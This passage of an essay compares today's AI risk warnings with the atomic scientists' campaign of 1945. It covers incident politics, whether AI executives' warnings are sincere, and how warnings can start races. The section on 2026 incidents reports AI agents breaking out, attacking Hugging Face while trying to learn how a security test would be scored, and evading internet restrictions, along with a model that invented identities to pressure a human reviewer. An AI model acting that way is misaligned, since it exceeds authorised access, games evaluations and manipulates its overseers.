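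Campaigners who follow this advice have to choose what to ask for. Warnings about jobs may win more support for AI regulation in general, but a law that protects jobs would do nothing to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system. Graham's study of arms control found that public opinion reliably influenced decisions only when at least 60 per cent of people supported a particular policy, and that support below 50 per cent rarely had any effect. General unease about AI will therefore have little influence in Washington until it becomes support for a specific measure.

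### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 the AI campaigners gained real incidents to cite, which served them better than a scenario. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their security test would be scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the news agency Anadolu. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) reports that Meta's agents had also broken out. He also describes a British government test in which an Anthropic model invented online identities to pressure a human reviewer.

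No one is known to have died in these incidents, and the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. But they gained access to outside systems without permission, a small version of what Hinton and Bengio warn about. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could before July, that AI agents escape only in thought experiments.

Within three months, the political response included the Senate draft on unsafe models, the bill to ban superintelligence and the White House Accord. Several developers also paused some of their work. The historian Niall Ferguson was unimpressed by the sudden agreement that the industry should slow down. In *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), he wrote that rational decisions are least likely just when everyone starts talking about an issue.

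None of this had produced a binding federal law by early December. Calling that a failure would be premature, because the Atomic Energy Act passed almost a year after Hiroshima. But Truman was on the atomic scientists' side within six months of the bombing, and few people expect Trump to side with the scientists warning about AI.

### How large a shock?

The campaign now faces the practical question of whether such incidents are enough. Garton Ash cites a paper from Chatham House, a British think tank, arguing that governments will coordinate on AI only after a major crisis. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who have studied the attempt at international atomic control, likewise think a shock widens what is politically possible.

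Garton Ash finds even the Chatham House view too optimistic. He puts the chance of some AI disaster at over 90 per cent but doubts that one would be enough to unite governments. A disaster would not hit all countries and companies equally, so some would still see an advantage in carrying on. He compares AI to ten Manhattan Projects run by competing companies, whereas a handful of states controlled nuclear weapons. He also points out that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, a quarter of a century after Hiroshima. The history of the 1940s supports his doubts, since the destruction of two cities helped to produce an American law within a year but no international agreement.

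People in AI safety often hope for a "warning shot", an incident that frightens governments into acting in time to prevent something worse. The controversy over fallout shows that this can happen. Hiroshima had not led to a treaty, but the much smaller shock of radioactive milk helped produce one. That treaty took nine years, though, and the danger did not get harder to control each month in the meantime.

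An incident can also push politics in an unwelcome direction. The spy arrests of February 1946 moved Congress towards secrecy within weeks. An attack by AI agents could persuade a government to take over the technology and hide it, or to build stronger agents for its own defence. Much of the political effect depends on which explanation people accept. Hinton and Bengio see the incidents of 2026 as early signs of a loss of control, while Yann LeCun calls them engineering failures. A demonstration can also fail to impress the public, as at Bikini, where people had expected more ships to sink and the more serious damage was invisible.

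Others object to waiting for any disaster. Yvette Cooper, the British Foreign Secretary, has written an essay urging governments to act before they witness an AI equivalent of Hiroshima. *The Real Hiroshima Risk*, by eaarthnet, attacks her essay for overlooking the power of the AI companies. If AI systems could permanently escape human control, as Chan and colleagues fear, nobody would be in a position to learn from the first real catastrophe. Slower harm might never produce a moment of shock. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, likens AI to nuclear winter, the long cooling of the climate that smoke from burning cities might cause, rather than to a sudden nuclear attack. It warns that comparisons with an attack encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

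The case against waiting for a catastrophe is logically the strongest of these positions, since nobody can reasonably want one as a means of persuasion. It is also the weakest politically, because a government that acts early has to accept sacrifices on evidence that many experts dispute, and the apple picker of 1946 is a fair guide to how most voters will respond.

Campaigners can also prepare for a shock without hoping for one. The War Department had its bill in Congress within two months of Hiroshima, while the scientists had no bill of their own and spent that autumn fighting the War Department's. If a serious AI disaster occurs, legislators will probably use whatever draft is ready. Designing a new agency or an international agreement takes much longer than signing a statement, so that work would have to start before the disaster.

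## Does it matter that many who warn are building AI?

By October 1945 the atomic scientists' wartime work was done. The government owned the bomb and the factories that made it. Szilard, who had filed patents on the nuclear chain reaction before the war, had sold his American rights to the government. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works at Hanford, had agreed to a profit of one dollar. Many of the campaigners were returning to universities, and none of them held shares whose value depended on the public's view of atomic energy.

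Many of the people who warn about AI are still building it, and their wealth often depends on the companies they warn about. Listeners therefore have reason to ask whether they exaggerate the danger for profit, and why they keep building AI if they believe what they say. Some of them run the companies. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares these executives to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Each executive can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

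### What the atomic scientists stood to gain

The atomic scientists had interests of their own. Physicists who fought the May–Johnson bill and its secrecy rules also wanted to publish, choose their own problems and write to colleagues abroad, all of which the Army had prevented for years.

The atomic scientists also wanted public money. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed a national foundation to pay for basic research, and Congress argued about it until 1950. In the meantime physicists turned to the Navy and the new Atomic Energy Commission. By 1949 the commission and the armed forces supplied nearly all the federal money for university research in the physical sciences. International control would also have created scientific jobs, because the proposed world agency was to run its own laboratories.

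Self-interest probably explains some of the physicists' energy in the fight over the Army's May–Johnson bill, but it doesn't explain why they put so much work into world control, which offered most of them no personal benefit. A cynic in 1946 could have accused them of frightening the public to win freedom and grants. But a scientist who mainly wanted grants had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Army. Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory relied on Army money, endorsed its bill. And when the Federation's leaders had to choose between the civilian commission and open science, they put the commission first.

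### What speaking out cost them

Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised Senator McMahon's committee, became the best-known target of the investigations that followed. He had directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, since late 1945. J. Parnell Thomas, the congressman who had tried to stall the Atomic Energy Act, became chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee in 1947. On 1 March 1948 a subcommittee under Thomas called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security".

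The subcommittee had not given Condon a hearing, and it offered no proof that he had passed on a secret. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him days before, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July. President Truman refused to give Congress his loyalty file. In September Truman told a meeting of scientists, with Condon on the platform, that rumour and vilification could make essential research impossible. Condon left the government in 1951 for the glass manufacturer Corning, but in 1954 the Navy suspended a security clearance he had just regained. He then resigned as Corning's director of research.

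Truman's own policy had made such cases easier to bring. In March 1947 he ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees, and boards could dismiss people on the word of informants they never met. Scientists who needed access to atomic secrets had to pass a further investigation. In 1949 Congress extended FBI checks to students on Atomic Energy Commission fellowships, including those whose research was not secret. The Federation of American Scientists set up a committee to help scientists under suspicion.

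Condon's troubles are weaker evidence of his sincerity than they may seem. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker foresaw it, and in the autumn of 1945 few campaigners expected loyalty hearings. By 1948 they knew the risk, and many stopped speaking, though they had probably not stopped worrying. Similarly, AI researchers who stay quiet or keep their jobs may still be worried.

### Contracts, shares and resignations

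AI researchers who speak out have mostly risked money. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused, as Kokotajlo did, to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. But employees deciding whether to speak could not know that OpenAI would not carry out the threat.

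*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter signed by thirteen current and former employees of AI companies in June 2024, asked the companies to end agreements that bar criticism of them over risks. It also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. If that failed, the signatories wanted employees to be free to go public without retaliation, provided they protected trade secrets. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

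On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X under his own name that he had left Anthropic, after three years of work on the initial training of models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, his posts had more than 170 million views by 14 September.

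Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, and employees need six before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still held shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, but he had publicly accused OpenAI too, which was unlikely to raise their value.

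Coxon's evidence was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make companies skip steps in their oversight. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports that he also claimed executives and leading researchers choose careful words in public but express fear in private. If that is true, it weakens the theory that the warnings are marketing, because we would then expect them to express more fear in public than in private.

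*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI eliminates all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Neither statement seems likely to have been marketing.

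### Amodei's plan and the companies' pauses

Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

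His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
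3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei did not propose to halt training, and he argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for other companies to accept, but it also makes support for the plan weak evidence that a company is willing to lose money.

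Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but soon qualified his agreement. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

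On 23 September Amodei and Altman took their warnings to the UN Security Council. Business executives also helped shape the atomic proposals of 1946, when vice-presidents of Monsanto and General Electric, two companies with a stake in atomic work, sat on the board that drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. But those executives signed a plan to put the dangerous plants under international ownership, whereas Amodei's three steps would let companies keep their models.

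The companies did stop some work. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. These pauses set OpenAI back, but they followed failures it had to fix anyway, and any company with a faulty product might have done the same.

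Anthropic's next step was less clearly forced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to make future models more capable. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

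### Marketing, or rules that shut out rivals

Critics make two charges that are easy to confuse. One is that warnings about AI are advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. The other is that the warnings serve regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that protect them from competitors.

The timing of the essays supports the first charge. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company went public on 19 November, in the largest stock market debut on record. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the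 company serious harm.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* contains the most detailed case against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and only Anthropic can say when it has done enough safety work to resume. The company kept releasing products, including new models in September and ten days before the share sale. It had also disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, so shareholders could already have read about what Amodei was presenting as a new act of restraint.

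But the prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour. A company that misleads investors in such a document can face heavy penalties, so the delay was very probably real, as the critic concedes. The rise in the share price proves little about the essay, because a big index provider was adding Anthropic that day, which forced many funds to buy. The warnings also have a drawback as advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI want businesses to let AI agents into their computer systems, and a story about agents breaking into other people's systems is unlikely to persuade them.

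Vice President JD Vance made the second charge on 14 September, when he told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not explain what the companies might be hiding, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*. In an interview that day he was more specific, and objected to any regulation that would protect the companies from antitrust law or create something like a cartel (Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*). On a podcast he added that anyone building Frankenstein should stop and give other companies the tools to defend themselves.

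The antitrust worry is reasonable. Amodei's second step asks competitors to agree on how fast they will develop their products, and he acknowledges that some forms of this cooperation are legally difficult. A shared speed limit also tends to keep the leading company ahead. The proposal alone is not enough to establish his motives, because a company that feared the technology but would fall behind if it slowed down alone would ask for the same thing as a company that wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

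Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) adds that federal rules could make open-source AI impossible, since it depends on having no central gatekeeper. Amodei has denied wanting this. In July 2026 he declined to join other companies in signing a statement supporting open models, but said that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Still, a rule that lets officials block unsafe models would be harder on developers who publish their weights, because they cannot correct a mistake afterwards. One can defend that burden on safety grounds, but it would also help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

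Foreign critics worry about how the warnings could affect America's rivals. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused him of seeking "regulatory monopolies". In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) of Chatham House thinks governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but should not let it become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

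Much of what Amodei asked for in November fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. He wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small competitors. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with the regulations. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company trying to use regulation for its own benefit would more likely ask for a single lenient federal law and protection from lawsuits.

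The companies' response to SB 1047 in California was less flattering. OpenAI opposed the bill a year after Altman had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This looks more like ordinary corporate behaviour than a plot to shut out rivals. Executives may sincerely worry about a danger and still resist a rule that would bind them.

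### Warnings from people without shares

In court, a statement that damages the person who makes it carries extra weight, because people rarely invent such things. Some AI warnings deserve extra weight for the same reason. Hubinger admitted that his employer lacked a plan, and Kokotajlo risked losing his shares to stay free to speak. An executive's general remark that AI is dangerous gets no extra weight from this reasoning, since it does the executive no harm and may even impress investors.

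The marketing theory also cannot explain warnings from academics such as Bengio and Russell, or from Hinton, who left Google before he spoke out. According to Common Dreams, Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, though nobody could estimate the chance reliably. Academics who study AI's risks also have an interest in alarm, which brings them attention and research grants. But the atomic scientists had much the same interests in 1945, and few people now think that Franck or Szilard warned about the bomb to win grants.

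Sceptics deserve the same scrutiny. Yann LeCun worked for Meta for most of the years in which he dismissed the danger, and has since founded a company based on the alternative designs he favours. Vance belongs to an administration that wants the industry to grow quickly. Disqualifying everyone with a financial or political interest would exclude nearly everyone who knows the technology well.

Academics can judge the general argument that advanced AI may escape control, but they rarely see a company's newest models. Employees see the models and the shortcuts, but many own shares in the company. The atomic scientists of 1945 had inside knowledge and no shares, which made them unusually good witnesses. The nearest equivalent today is someone who recently left an AI company, such as Coxon, and he can only describe what he saw before he left.

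### What would tell the two readings apart

The best evidence is a commitment that a company keeps even when keeping it hurts. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2023 it promised that before it reached one class of dangerous models, it would define the safety level for the next. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without fully doing so. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define thresholds for the next level, though without the detailed warning signs it had first promised. In February 2026 it gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. But Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

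Anthropic has also begun to keep the promise about evaluators. It let METR, the non-profit that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, examine internal data and interview staff. METR then estimated that the company was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company trying to look restrained would not have chosen that finding. If evaluators can keep publishing such results without the company's permission, and can confirm from internal records when training stopped and resumed, outsiders will no longer have to rely on Amodei's word for the delay.

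Anthropic will face another test in January, when it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. A further delay while a competitor is catching up would be much stronger evidence than the six-week delay announced just after a record share sale. Starting on time would prove little either way, unless the evaluators disagreed with the decision.

Private documents would help too. Executives should sound more frightened in internal messages than in their speeches if Coxon is right, and calmer if the marketing theory is right. Investigations and lawsuits sometimes reveal such messages, as they did with the tobacco companies, whose scientists knew far more about the dangers of smoking than the companies admitted.

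The companies' lobbying in the new Congress will probably be the most useful evidence, because outsiders can observe much of it. Legislators will have to decide whether a federal law overrides stricter state laws, who chooses the auditors, and whether antitrust officials supervise any cooperation on pacing that the law permits. If Anthropic and OpenAI support strict versions of these rules and oppose amendments that would weaken them, the capture charge will be much weaker. If their lobbyists quietly ask for the opposite of what Amodei has written, Vance's suspicion will look justified, though the danger itself may be just as real.

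## Can warnings speed up a race?

A sincere warning can still do harm. If scientists tell a government that a technology could decide the next war, the government may decide that it wants the technology. Race framing means describing the development of a technology as a contest that one's own side must win, and a warning can lead to it in four steps:

1. People with inside knowledge warn that a technology could decide wars or destroy a civilisation.
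2. Officials who had ignored it conclude that it is worth having.
3. They fear that a rival will think the same and get it first.
4. They start a programme or speed one up, and the rival responds when it finds out.

Al-Qaeda went through the first two steps. In 1999 its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in a memo that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda's efforts with these weapons achieved little.

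But a warning adds nothing if officials already know what the technology can do. Anyone who blames a warning for a race has to show that the programme would have started later or stayed smaller without the warning.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried for years to keep the idea quiet. Early in 1939, after chemists in Berlin discovered fission, he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris not to publish measurements suggesting a chain reaction might work, but the group published them anyway. That April the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office that the first country to use nuclear explosives would have an unsurpassable advantage.

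Szilard drafted his own warning that summer, and Einstein signed it. In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein told President Roosevelt that a single uranium bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He also mentioned that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

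In his letter to Roosevelt, Einstein asked for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, money for university experiments and attention to the supply of uranium ore. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) overstates this request when it describes the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with a grant of $6,000, and for two years the government did little more.

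The decisive push came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few pounds of a rare form of uranium. They warned that nobody could use it without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon" (quoted in Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*). But they also urged Britain to start production quickly, arguing that the only answer to a German bomb would be the threat to use one in return. In 1941 a British committee confirmed that a bomb was feasible, and the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant went to the United States to press the case. Roosevelt approved a serious programme on 9 October.

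This history supports the four steps but suggests that fear alone was not enough to complete them. Fear of Germany persuaded Roosevelt to set up a committee with a small budget, but he approved a large programme only after a calculation showed that the bomb would probably work.

### Staying after the German threat had gone

The German army started a uranium project in September 1939, so Szilard's fear was reasonable. But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a large bomb programme. Belfield gives three reasons: a bomb would take three or four years, labour and materials were short, and Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. The third reason, which comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, probably mattered least.

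The Allies learned only in late 1944 that Germany had no significant bomb programme. That November, an American intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and found some of the best evidence of this in the papers of von Weizsäcker, the physicist whom Einstein had mentioned as a reason to worry.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project only to deter Hitler. He asked to leave when he heard that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Belfield quotes, says that officials threatened to deport Rotblat unless he kept his reasons secret. In Rotblat's own, milder account, he agreed to tell colleagues that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

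Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on these grounds. In a 1985 essay, he listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. The war with Japan was a real reason to stay, but it was not why most of them had joined. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, said decades later that he couldn't understand why he had not left when Germany surrendered. The programme had started out of fear of a rival, but it could now continue without that fear.

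### Russell's threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell shared the atomic scientists' aim of world government. In an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in October 1946, he argued that the United States and its allies should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority, even at the risk of war. He thought the Soviets would probably give in. If they did not, he expected war sooner or later, and he thought it would be far worse once both sides had atomic bombs.

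Newspapers reported in 1948 that Russell had called for an attack on the Soviet Union. He denied for years that he had favoured preventive war, then acknowledged in a 1959 BBC interview that he had been willing to threaten it. His defenders point out that he wanted a threat, not an attack, but a threat works only if the other side believes it, and Russell accepted that the West might have to carry it out.

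Russell described the bomb as a danger to everyone, not as a prize. He added that the American monopoly would soon end and concluded that the West had to use its lead while it lasted. Truman never made the threat, so Russell's essay is evidence of where such reasoning can lead, not of its effect on American policy.

Some AI warnings have the same structure. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, called in Time magazine for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that countries should be willing to bomb any data centre that violated the ban. He wanted it to bind his own country too, and he named no enemy. But a government that saw only its rivals' data centres as the danger could still use his argument to justify an attack.

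### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led to the argument over the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In late October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met under Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including James Conant, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

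Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Karl Compton wanted to build the hydrogen bomb. Two of the movement's old allies joined them. Senator McMahon, who had sponsored the scientists' bill in 1946, told Truman that catastrophe was almost certain if the Russians got the weapon first. Harold Urey, who had written "I'm a Frightened Man" four years earlier, said in January 1950 that he was very unhappy to conclude that the United States should build the bomb, but that the country must not deliberately lose the arms race.

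The members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice but to go ahead.

In this case, the fear of losing a race outweighed a warning. The advisers described the danger in the strongest terms, and supporters agreed that the weapon was terrible but took this as a reason not to be the second to build it. The warning can hardly have caused the decision, because the advisers gave it in secret and Teller had wanted the weapon since 1942.

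The supporters were also right about the rival. Soviet physicists had been working on the problem since 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Even so, a country in a real race does not always have to rush. The physicist Herbert York, who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the United States could have waited for clear signs of a Soviet weapon and still caught up in time.

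### Were they really in a race?

Belfield's essay is the best-known attempt to draw a lesson for AI from such cases. He pairs the Manhattan Project with the "missile gap". In November 1957 an advisory panel told President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By the summer of 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviets to have several hundred by about 1960. Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and declined to join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones.

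Belfield argues that in both cases good people sped up a dangerous technology because they wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy. He thinks the atomic bomb may have come a decade early as a result. A bomb built after Stalin's death in 1953 might have been easier to control. He fears that AI researchers will one day back a crash programme because they think a rival is close, and he advises them to first make sure that the rival is really racing. He also tells them to distrust claims of a race that rest on secret information, and to remember that no such programme can succeed without scientists.

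Belfield's readers raised two good objections. The first was that he was judging with hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin, which places the mistake after 1942, when better intelligence could have shown them that they were racing alone. The second objection was to his choice of cases, since governments have also underestimated rivals, as Groves did with the Soviet bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and had never claimed that mistaken races are the rule.

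His claim about the lost decade is the weakest part of his argument. It assumes that without the war the United States would not have paid for a bomb, and that nobody else would have built one first. Both are possible, but the British had worked out that a bomb was feasible before the Americans took the idea seriously.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds a complication to Belfield's advice to check on the rival. In its mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing.

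If *e* is zero, nobody gains by cutting safety. As *e* approaches 1, teams see a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster and take bigger risks. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because teams that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Learning that a rival has no programme would calm a race, as Belfield hopes, but learning that it is four months behind might not.

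### Companies that grew out of a warning

The AI companies provide the best evidence that warnings can start a race. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's history supports Altman's claim, though he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic.

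Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues, who wanted more emphasis on safety, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause.

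Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons the bomb's makers gave for building it, and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. One difference is that the Manhattan Project's scientists feared a wartime enemy, while OpenAI's founders feared a company a few miles away.

Large companies would have pursued AI without these warnings. Google and Facebook both had research groups working on neural networks by 2013, for commercial reasons. But without the fear of superintelligence, OpenAI probably would not have been founded, at least not in 2015, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Google and others hurry. The warnings therefore probably made the race start earlier and certainly influenced who is in it.

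### A Manhattan Project for AI

It is harder to show that warnings have influenced governments. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted superintelligence within the decade, warned that people might lose control of it, and argued that the United States had to build it before China did. He expected the government to take over the work in something like a new Manhattan Project.

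That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered no good evidence that China was racing for such a system. The commissioners may well have read Aschenbrenner's essay, which was popular in Washington, but they were already suspicious of China and had been warning about its technology for two decades.

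Officials in the second Trump administration adopted the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project. Gibbons reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project "and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He wrote that the country was in a race for global technology dominance.

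The order is much more modest than that language. It tells the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI systems can speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. It does not set up a programme to build superintelligence. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post argues that the comparison hides a loss of state power, because Washington owned the Manhattan Project but will be little more than a tenant of the technology companies in this one.

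The scientists' warnings don't appear to have motivated the Genesis Mission. Trump wrote about discovery and dominance, and he doesn't believe the warnings. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the president called efforts to slow development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. These politicians want to race because they think AI is valuable. People who say that AI will surpass humans at everything help convince them of that, but so do the impressive products that companies release.

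### How Beijing heard the call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China and also for export controls against it, because he thought a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

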